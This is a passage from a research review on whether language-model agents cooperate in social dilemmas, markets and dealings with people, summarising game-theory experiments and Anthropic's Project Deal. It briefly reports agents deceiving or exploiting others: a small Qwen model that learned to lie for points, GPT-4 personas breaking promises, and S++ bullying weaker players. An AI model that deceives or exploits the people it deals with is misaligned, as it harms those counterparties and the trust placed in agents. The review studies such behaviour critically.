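Most comparisons so far change several things at once. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic also trained it differently, and o1 likewise differs from GPT-4o in both capability and training. A better test would vary capability while keeping the training and instructions the same. The easiest way is to vary how long one model reasons. Tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did this, but new tests would need current models and many more runs. Developers could also train several sizes of a model on the same data and with the same rewards.

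Experiments that compare models of different capability should tell each agent its goal. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did this, so their results don't separate how well a model reasons from what it assumes its goal is. An agent that defects may have misjudged the consequences, or it may have correctly inferred that it was supposed to maximise its own points. Running each model once with a selfish goal and once with the goal of helping the group would separate these explanations.

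It would also help to test the same models both in games where cooperation is selfishly rational and in games where it isn't. If capability mainly helps agents pursue their goals, more capable selfish agents should defect more in single-round games and cooperate more when the game repeats or a contract is available. If they defect more in both kinds of game, the worry about reasoning models is justified. If they cooperate more even in single-round games, despite instructions to be selfish, training has given them a preference for cooperation that has little to do with capability.

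Testing the theory of bargaining failure requires a different experiment, in which a profitable deal always exists and the researchers control who knows what. If both sides know each other's values, capable agents should miss almost no deals. If the values are hidden and can't be proved, the seller in the earlier example loses half of its sales however well it reasons. Researchers could then add ways to verify claims or bind the parties to a deal, and see whether more capable agents make better use of them. A result cited by DiGiovanni and Clifton suggests that agents trained by reinforcement learning could do badly in such a test. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way to negotiate with hidden values failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent that only imitated human negotiators.

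## Whether cooperation survives among unfamiliar agents and under competition

Most of the groups in the previous section consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show what kind of cooperator the model is. For example, over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always cooperates earns 20 points against a copy of itself, and so does one that plays tit-for-tat. Against a player that always defects, the program that always cooperates earns nothing and tit-for-tat earns 9. A firm that tested its agent only against copies of itself wouldn't know which kind it was deploying.

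In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated in 56.1 percent of their decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most of the language models cooperated about as often in both conditions. A Qwen model cooperated in every round either way, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent. This looks like a habit, though a generous agent might also do this on purpose, since its cooperation helps any partner.

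### A game in which giving can be pointless

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game in which habit can be distinguished from generosity. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings together with probability p, which they know from the start. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

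If everyone gives an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at every risk level, because one player has at most 40 units to give and can't reach the target alone. Everyone giving an equal share is also an equilibrium when p is at least one half, because a player who gave less would make the group miss the target and could then expect to keep no more than 20.

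When p is zero, there is nothing to protect, and a player who gives destroys its own money without helping anyone. Neither caution nor kindness can explain giving in that case.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind that firms might deploy in large numbers. First, six copies of each model played together at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100 percent:

| Model | Average given at zero risk, out of 40 | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
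| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk as at any other level. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every positive risk level, from 10 to 100 percent. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

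Some agents also wasted a lot, which the success rates don't show. The Gemini and Grok agents both reached the target every time, but the Grok agents kept contributing after the pool was full and ended up with a quarter of what the Gemini agents had.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. It said that the group "must" reach the target, mentioned the equal split twice and never gave the player a goal. With more neutral wording, the same four models still gave at zero risk. When the researchers then added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", Claude's average gift at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.1 to 4.8, but Grok still gave 36.7.

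Even with this selfish goal, Claude and Gemini gave about 20 units at 10 percent risk, although members of a group that gave nothing could expect to keep 36 units each. Both models could apparently identify the better plan, since they mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked, in separate calls during games with the original prompt, which of the two plans yields more on average. A very cautious player might still prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90 percent chance of 40, so giving at low risk is weaker evidence of habit than giving at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at 10 percent risk (7.7 units) to giving a full share at 90 percent.

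### Partners who behave differently

In each of another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. Some of these always gave nothing and others always gave 4. The best reply to both kinds is to give nothing, because the target either can't be reached or will be reached without the model's help, but no model did this. The models played only 186 of the 1,000 games perfectly, and in all of those the best reply was the fair share.

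The models didn't know that their partners were following scripts, so giving something in the early rounds could be a sensible way to learn about them. How much each model gave once nothing could change the outcome is a fairer test. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped giving at that point. Qwen gave another 12 units per game with partners who gave nothing and 8 with partners who gave the maximum, while Grok gave 11 and 16 in the same two cases. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this late giving may be due to bad arithmetic.

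The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* slightly overstates the results, since the models did react to their partners. For every model except Grok, partner type explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in what the model gave, while risk explained at most 5 percent. These reactions were not always useful. Qwen, for example, gave about 30 of its 40 units when nobody else gave anything, and about 20 when everyone else gave the maximum.

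Huynh and colleagues then tested every pair of models in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents had reached the target in every game, with each agent giving exactly 2 per round. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, 2 short of the target. When the pool stood at 108 before the last round, 2 more from each agent would have reached the target, but Qwen gave nothing 92 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for Gemini.

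Claude Haiku's groups never failed in 30 games with the same partner, because Claude tends to give slightly more than its share. Gemini gives exactly its share, which earns more among copies but means the group fails if another agent makes a mistake. However, more generous models attract free riders. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

Adapting to a partner can also end cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes games between four models of different sizes. When they answered directly, the models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Every pairing that included the eight-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection. The larger models were right to stop cooperating with a committed defector, but their perfect record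 with each other didn't predict what would happen with a different partner.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The contest tested agents in richer situations than choosing between numbers. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, agree on a pub with friends or play dilemmas on a reality show. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used new scenarios and unfamiliar co-players.

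In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperation going despite a few outsiders. In others, the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents and had to work out how they behaved. The organisers included some groups that offered no real chance of cooperation, to see whether agents would protect themselves.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent that the organisers describe as rational. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, while the worst agents were especially poor at discouraging bad behaviour in others.

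These scores are little evidence about current models, because all the agents ran on Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, which sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several teams scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which is a more lasting finding. Smith and colleagues suspect that these teams had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. More varied practice might help, as it did for the small networks that learned to cooperate by training against random opponents.

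### Copies that fail at the same moment

Groups made up only of Qwen agents had the same last-round problem. Nearly all the agents stopped giving in round ten, so their groups almost never reached the target. Every group would have reached it if each agent had repeated its previous move.

This resembles Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the agents all defected at once. The same conformity appeared in tasks with many more options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

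Agents that make the same mistake at the same time can bring down a shared system. Suppose a service fails whenever at least four of its six users overuse it at once, and each user does so 10 percent of the time. If the users act independently, the service fails about 0.13 percent of the time. If they are copies that always act alike, it fails 10 percent of the time, even though each user overuses it no more often than before.

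Acting alike can sometimes help agents cooperate. The Q-learners that escaped mutual defection did so because they shared their estimates and switched together. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But if many firms build on the same few models, some similarity will remain.

### Why selection within one group rewards giving less

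Competition adds another problem, because owners may replace agents that earn less than others. In the game with the target of 120, suppose the risk is 90 percent, five players give 20 units each and the sixth gives 18, so the pool falls two units short. The sixth player has 22 units left and can expect to keep 2.2 of them, while the others have 20 left and can expect to keep 2. If the sixth player had given two more units, everybody would have kept 20. Giving less reduces its expected earnings by nearly 18 units but puts them above those of the other players.

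All six players face the same pool and the same lottery, so within a group the player who gives less always expects to earn more, unless missing the target is certain to wipe out everyone's money. If owners look only at their own group and copy the agent that earned the most, they will copy the one that gave the least, even if its low giving made the group miss the target.

Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if the five models competed this way, using the payoffs from their games. At each step, a randomly chosen agent compares itself with another and switches to the other's model with probability

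1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more the other earns. With no difference, the agent switches half the time. If the other earns two units more, it switches 88 percent of the time. A new model enters only rarely, and it either takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives.

The size of the population decides what an agent compares itself with. At 90 percent risk, one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents earned 9.52 on average and the Gemini agents earned 9.16. If these six are the whole population, Qwen is ahead. Now put the same Qwen agent in a population of 30 that forms random groups of six. It still earns 9.52. Each Gemini agent has only a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with it, and earns 20 otherwise, so it can expect

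(5/29) · 9.16 + (24/29) · 20 ≈ 18.1

units. Gemini is now far ahead.

The table shows which model is most common in the long run, its share, and how often groups of the surviving models reach the target.

| Risk | Population of 6 | Target reached | Population of 30 | Target reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Qwen, 89% | 9% | Qwen, about 100% | 0% |
| 50% | Qwen, 66% | 28% | Gemini, about 100% | 100% |
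| 90% | Qwen, 47% | 47% | Gemini, about 100% | 100% |

Picking a model at random would reach the target about 75 percent of the time at all three risk levels, so selection within a single group is worse than no selection. At 10 percent risk, Qwen wins in both populations because missing the target does little damage. At the higher risks, a population of only seven or eight agents is enough for Gemini to win instead.

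These winners depend on which models are included. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna wins in the population of six, and without Gemini it wins in the population of 30 at the two higher risks. The winners also depend on the prompt, since Qwen's tendency to give nothing in the last round varied a lot with the wording. The explanation for the switch is more reliable than the specific winners in the table.

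### Starting conditions and larger groups

A population's final state also depends on its starting state. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs. The neutral strategies were nearly as cooperative as the cooperative ones, and mostly played something like tit-for-tat.

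Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. GPT-4o's strategies from the simplest prompt earned these averages per round:

| | B is aggressive | B is cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is aggressive | A gets 1.81, B gets 1.81 | A gets 2.09, B gets 1.55 |
| A is cooperative | A gets 1.55, B gets 2.09 | A gets 3.00, B gets 3.00 |

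Each kind does best against its own kind, so aggressive and cooperative populations can both sustain themselves. The researchers then simulated populations of twelve players, in which those with more points were more likely to be copied, until only one attitude remained. Starting with four players of each attitude, aggression took over in 14 percent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4 percent with Claude's. If all attitudes had been equally successful, aggression would have taken over in 33 percent of runs.

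When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, aggression won 66 percent of the GPT-4o runs. In that population, aggressive, cooperative and neutral players all earn about 1.94 points per round, so chance determines the winner and aggression wins about two thirds of the time, matching its starting share. Claude's aggressive strategies were weaker and won only 36 percent of the time.

Mistakes often helped aggressive strategies. When each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping, players found it harder to tell an attack from an accident. Claude's aggressive strategies had already become more effective when it was asked to criticise and rewrite its strategies. With mistakes added, they came to dominate 37 percent of the balanced populations, slightly more than chance. Both models are old, but the same opposing pressures should exist for any strategies with payoffs like these.

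In a follow-up with newer small models, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each gave an assistant either a selfish or a collective attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. The assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. The percentages show how close the total payoff came to the best possible, with 0 as the worst:

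| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Shared target | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

This is compatible with the finding that a population of 30 does better than a population of six, because the two studies varied different things. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and enlarged the population, which helps cooperation by providing more groups to compare with. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups, which hurts cooperation.

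One reason is that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. If half the population is cooperative, a cooperator in a group of four has a 1 in 8 chance that its three partners are all cooperative too, and such groups do well enough for others to copy them. In a group of 64, this almost never happens. In the public goods game, the temptation to keep one's contribution also grows with group size, because a giver gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

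The assistants could see how many others had cooperated, but not which ones. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection favours cooperators in simulations where players could usually retaliate against a particular opponent or charge it under a contract. Anonymous users of a shared web service are more like the groups of 64 than the players in those simulations.

### Why models that give for nothing also defect

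Models from the same companies give away money for no benefit in one experiment and defect almost every time in another. Differences in the instructions and the games explain most of this contrast.

| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Could cooperating pay a selfish player? | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huynh and colleagues, zero risk | None | No | Four of five gave 18 to 37 units out of 40 |
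| Huynh and colleagues, zero risk | Own payoff | No | Four of five gave 0 to 5 units |
| Huynh and colleagues, 90% risk | Own payoff | Yes, if the others give enough | Three of five gave about 20 units |
| Tewolde and colleagues, single prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff | No | Five of six almost always defected |

In both the second and fourth rows, models usually stop cooperating when they know that only their own payoff counts and that cooperating can't increase it. The third row looks more cooperative mainly because its game is different: a player who expects the others to give their shares does best by giving its own. Cooperating is never a player's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

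Comparing Gemini 3 Flash's behavior across two studies supports this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose example prompt gives the payoffs but no goal. Gemini 3 Flash defected in the single rounds run by Tewolde and colleagues but cooperated 56.8 percent of the time in the ten-round game. However, the Gemini 3 models cooperated only while the other player could still respond. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate started at 86.9 percent, stayed above 54 percent through round nine and fell to zero in round ten.

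Not every model followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. So when the instructions are vague, models do seem to fall back on a default behavior that differs between companies. A clear selfish goal overrides that default in most models, though apparently not in Grok 4.20.

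This matters for deployment because real instructions fall somewhere in between. A purchasing agent told to "get us a good deal" has a goal, but nobody has told it that the supplier's losses don't count.

### Testing deployed agents against each other

None of these experiments put deployed agents from different firms, running on their owners' actual instructions, into a social dilemma with money at stake. Anthropic's office market had real goods and prices, but every agent was a Claude model, and haggling over a used item is different from contributing to a shared resource.

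A better test would have several firms enter their agents and pay each firm what its agent wins. The organisers would draw partners at random and include models the agents had not met in training. They would also vary the payoff for cooperation between games and include rounds in which an agent's choice can no longer affect the outcome. An agent that cooperates out of habit would give about the same throughout, while one with a strategy would give less when giving is pointless and respond to partners that free-ride. Each agent should play once with its owner's own instructions and once with an explicit selfish goal, so that the organisers can trace a change in behaviour to the wording.

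The organisers could test selection by letting the owners switch models between rounds. Some owners would see only their own group's scores, and others would see everyone's. If the calculation by Huynh and colleagues applies here, owners who see only their own group's scores should gradually switch to agents that give less, even as their own winnings fall.

The test would need to be repeated with each new generation of models. In Affonso's results, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent. When a firm updates its agent to a newer model, the agent may keep its name but cooperate much more or less than before.

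## Whether agents and people can sustain cooperation with each other

People already deal with AI agents in two ways. Some face an agent directly, like the human suppliers who negotiate with agents that the company Pactum runs for Walmart (an example from Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*). Others send an agent to deal with someone else's agent and see only the result, as the employees in Anthropic's office market did. People who face an agent can test it, punish it or feel guilty about cheating it, while people who send one make most of their choices in advance, by picking the agent and giving it instructions.

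### Why people exploit machines they expect to cooperate

Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested two explanations. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might feel free to take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. American participants played a game once, for money, knowing whether their co-player was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

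The trust game separates the two explanations best. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. By then the second player knows the first has trusted them, so fear of being exploited can't explain a selfish choice.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. These are the percentages of participants who cooperated:

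| Game and role | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first player | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Trust game, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

American second players shared with a human more than twice as often as with an AI, although they had expected both to cooperate about equally often (79 percent for humans, 83 percent for AIs). A wish to beat machines doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Americans cooperated at similar rates with humans and AIs in a stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator lowers a player's own score but leaves the other player even worse off.

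The Japanese participants also felt guiltier about exploiting an AI. They rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for the Americans. The ten-point gap among Japanese second players was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, so people in Japan might still exploit machines somewhat more than they exploit humans. Participants read a description of the AI that didn't mention an owner. Most commercial agents act for someone who loses money when the agent does, and people might feel guiltier about taking money from that person.

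### An algorithm that made promises

In repeated games, a machine can respond to being exploited, and it may also be able to talk. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) first compared 25 algorithms and found that S++ did best overall. S++ chooses among fair and greedy strategies, dropping those whose expected earnings fall below a threshold that it adjusts according to its recent earnings. It cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. People also often failed to cooperate with each other in these games.

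The researchers then added messages. The new version, S#, used phrases from a fixed list to announce what its current strategy would do, and it considered its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy. In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both in pairs of people and in pairs of a person and S#, and the two kinds of pair did about equally well.

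Pairs of S# did better than either. Once two S# players started cooperating, they usually continued, and they generally did what they said they would do. Many people stopped cooperating when it was working, which almost always lowered their own score, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

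However, the computer interface hid who the partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing a machine. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# also often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't send them messages.

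### Whether it matters that people know

Language models can hold a conversation, which might make up for the effect of telling people they are playing an AI. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people in Britain play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Those paired with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 knew they were playing an AI chatbot. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none.

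Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it only slightly more, to 85 percent. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, though this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

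GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and then mostly played tit-for-tat. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of the games without chat, and in those games the person was almost always the first to defect. Defecting first was usually a bad idea, because it gained 7 points once but lost an expected 52 (13 in each of about four more rounds) if cooperation never resumed. Some people seem to have learned this, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three.

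The experiment doesn't show what disclosure does on its own, since everyone paired with the model knew what it was. The experiment also had no pairs of people who played without chat, so it can't show whether people treat a silent model worse than a silent person. Anwar and Georgalos cite three other studies, all from 2025, in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI.

Wang and colleagues did vary the label. Their 1,152 participants, mostly Chinese university students, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time, after both sides had sent two messages. Some participants knew that they were facing a machine or a human. Others learned only that the partner could be either. The machines were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas:

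- The cooperative persona tried to get the most for both players together, and almost always cooperated.
- The selfish persona looked only after its own points, and mostly defected.
- The fair persona cared about both players' points but slightly more about its own. It usually cooperated but sometimes broke its word, mostly because it feared being exploited or ending up with less than its partner.

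People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people, and significantly less with the other two kinds. The main results were the same whether or not people knew their partner was a machine.

The result for the cooperative agents resembles what Karpus and colleagues found in America, so exploiting friendly machines isn't limited to the West. It also fits with the high cooperation in Britain, where participants met the same model again in the next round and it punished defection. The Chinese participants never met the same agent twice, so they could exploit a cooperative agent without consequences.

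The fair agents' success is harder to explain, because defecting against them also went unpunished. Wang and colleagues suggest that people saw them as more like humans, who cooperate but won't tolerate everything. According to the reported coefficients, human cooperation peaked with agents that broke just under a fifth of their promises. This result doesn't justify building agents that occasionally lie, because the curve behind it pools three personas that also differed in other ways, and Wang and colleagues say their findings are correlations.

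### Sending an agent to play instead

Sending an agent might help people cooperate, because the agent can stick to a plan that its owner would abandon after one disappointing round. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, in which a group that fails to fill a shared pool may lose its savings. In this study the risk of loss was 90 percent, and the agents were simple rules that their owners couldn't change once the game had begun.

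| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people picked from five types | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| People and agents together | 16 | 69% |

These groups are too few to support firm conclusions. Thirteen of 15 groups succeeded with agents that people had picked, compared with 8 of 12 without agents. If agents made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still occur by chance about one time in five. The agents in the mixed groups came from successful groups in the customised treatment, but the mixed groups didn't succeed much more often than groups without agents.

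When people customised their agents, 41 percent chose a rule that compensated for others, such as giving 4 units whenever the rest of the group had given too little. Only 10 percent chose one that reciprocated. Compensating helps a group reach its target, but it is the reverse of tit-for-tat because it rewards players who give less.

A larger follow-up was less favourable to delegation. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk. Each group played once, then played an unexpected second game, before which people could reprogram their agents. People who delegated contributed in more rounds than those who played for themselves. When the only choices were 0, 2 or 4 units per round, their groups also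 gave more in total but were no more likely to reach the target.

When players could also give 1 or 3 units, groups that played for themselves reached the target 91 percent of the time in both games, significantly more often than groups that delegated. People can watch the pool and add what is missing, while a rule written in advance tends to give too much or too little. With three choices, the delegating groups gave 92 units on average in the first game and 80 in the second. The second average was right at the target, so some groups fell below it. Contributions within a group were also more unequal when people delegated. A language model could presumably adjust its contributions during the game, but delegating to an agent with that freedom is also less of a commitment.

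Delegation can also make people less honest. Terrucha and colleagues cite experiments in which people who delegated to machines, or just dealt with them, became more selfish and cheated more. In one experiment, people could escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe research in which people built negotiating agents that were more selfish than people are when they negotiate in person. Other researchers, using different games, found that people behaved more fairly when they acted through a machine.

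The type of game may explain part of this disagreement. In the collective-risk game, an owner whose agent gives too little may lose everything along with the rest of the group. In a negotiation, whatever an agent concedes goes to the other side. An owner may also avoid finding out how the agent gets its results. The small Qwen model that learned to lie about rock-paper-scissors was instructed to maximise its points but was not instructed to deceive, so an owner can benefit from a lie without asking for one.

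### Unequal agents in Project Deal

Another problem is that some people have better agents than others, as in Project Deal, Anthropic's office market. In the two versions that mixed models, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees didn't know which model they had. One employee's broken folding bike sold for $38 in a version where Haiku represented the seller, and for $65 to the same buyer in another version where Opus did.

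People with Opus got better prices and completed about two more deals. Participants took part in five or six deals per version on average, so the price difference alone, at roughly $2.50 per deal, would come to about $14 for someone who started with $100.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that nobody noticed.

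Baronchelli attributes the lack of awareness to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That is true of ordinary markets, but Anthropic showed participants their results from all four versions before asking for a ranking. Some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. In either case, someone who doesn't notice a bad deal won't use a right to contest it.

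Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher initial asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In this small market, the model mattered more than the instructions, so people with a weak agent probably couldn't have made up the difference by wording their instructions better.

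They would have to upgrade, and that can become a social dilemma of its own. Suppose the stronger model costs an extra $1 per deal. A buyer who upgrades pays $2.45 less for an item and comes out $1.45 ahead. A seller who upgrades gets $2.68 more and comes out $1.68 ahead. If both upgrade and the two effects add up, the price rises by only 23 cents, so the buyer is $1.23 worse off than if neither had upgraded, and the seller is 77 cents worse off. Each side still does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. But the stronger model's extra deals could make the upgrade worthwhile for both if those deals are good.

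People without an agent may be even worse off. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which assistants based on language models chose between comparable products and between comparable papers. The assistants favoured descriptions written by language models more strongly than human judges did.

### Agents that give in and agents that push

If a developer made an agent kind to everyone, people would take advantage of it. Ophelia Deroy, senior author of the 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it is "cooperative no matter what". She warns that if drivers never let self-driving cars join the traffic, the cars will jam the side roads. In commerce, an agent that always cooperates would give away its principal's money. Some of the models Huynh and colleagues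 tested were generous in this way and kept contributing even when their contributions could no longer help anyone.

An agent that is hard to exploit may start exploiting others, and S++ shows how one rule can lead to both. When it met a copy of itself in the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, it first tried to bully the copy and switched to fair play after that failed. Against a weaker learning algorithm, the bullying worked, so S++ continued and the other algorithm learned to accept less. A person who gives in easily might get the same treatment. Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude to resist cheating but later dropped that training because it had contributed to misbehaviour.

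People may also trust a well-behaved model too much. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that, with chat before every round, 40 percent of people paired with GPT-5.2 cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those paired with a person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against people, but nobody seemed to use it against the model. The estimates are rough because unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat differ only after a defection, and fewer than one round in six followed one. If the estimates are right, a less honest model that started out just as friendly could take advantage of many of these people.

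In its August 2026 post on multiagent systems, Anthropic argues that adjusting an agent's general level of trust can't solve this, because more suspicion prevents some mistakes and causes others. People instead trust conditionally. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain from their testimony but still protect a lone witness. Agents don't yet have comparable institutions, and they enter a market with no reputation to lose.

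Tit-for-tat is conditional in this sense, and GPT-5.2 did well with it. But an agent using it needs a clear sign that the other side has defected. Players get one after every round of the prisoner's dilemma, though they often don't in a sale. A buyer's agent that pays $65 for a used bike can't easily tell whether the seller needed $65 or would have taken $38.

### Looking for a balance that lasts

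A balance between owners and the people their agents deal with would be stable if owners couldn't earn more by making their agents tougher or softer, and people couldn't earn more by pushing the agents harder. The experiments so far can't show whether such a balance exists, because no owner could adjust an agent in response to what people did. The two experiments with language models also gave people little time to learn, since one had seven short games and the other had ten rounds. Crandall and colleagues used games of 50 rounds or more in their first study with people, but the agents in it weren't language models.

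Researchers could test this in an experiment lasting several weeks. Owners would choose how quickly their agents retaliate and forgive, and could change these settings at any time. People would play repeatedly for money and could tell each other which tricks worked. Some would meet the same agent again, while others would always meet new ones. Researchers should also tell some participants that a real person loses money when the agent does, since guilt seems to matter. The experiment should run in several countries.

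If owners settled on agents that retaliate and then forgive, and people earned about as much with these agents as with other people, that would be good evidence of stable cooperation. If the agents kept getting tougher while people's earnings fell, competition between owners would be undermining cooperation. Cooperation might be stable only when people meet the same agent again, since otherwise nothing deters either side from cheating.

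To measure how the gains from haggling are split when one side has a stronger agent or no agent, researchers would need to know what each item is worth to both sides. Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $80. A sale then creates $50 of value, and a price of $65 gives the seller $35 of it and the buyer $15. Anthropic asked its employees about their selling and buying prices before the market opened, so it could already estimate the split for many of the deals. In a further experiment, researchers could show people what others had paid for similar items and let them switch agents. If those with weak agents still didn't switch, the market would be unlikely to correct the inequality by itself.

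## Who should set and enforce the rules between agents

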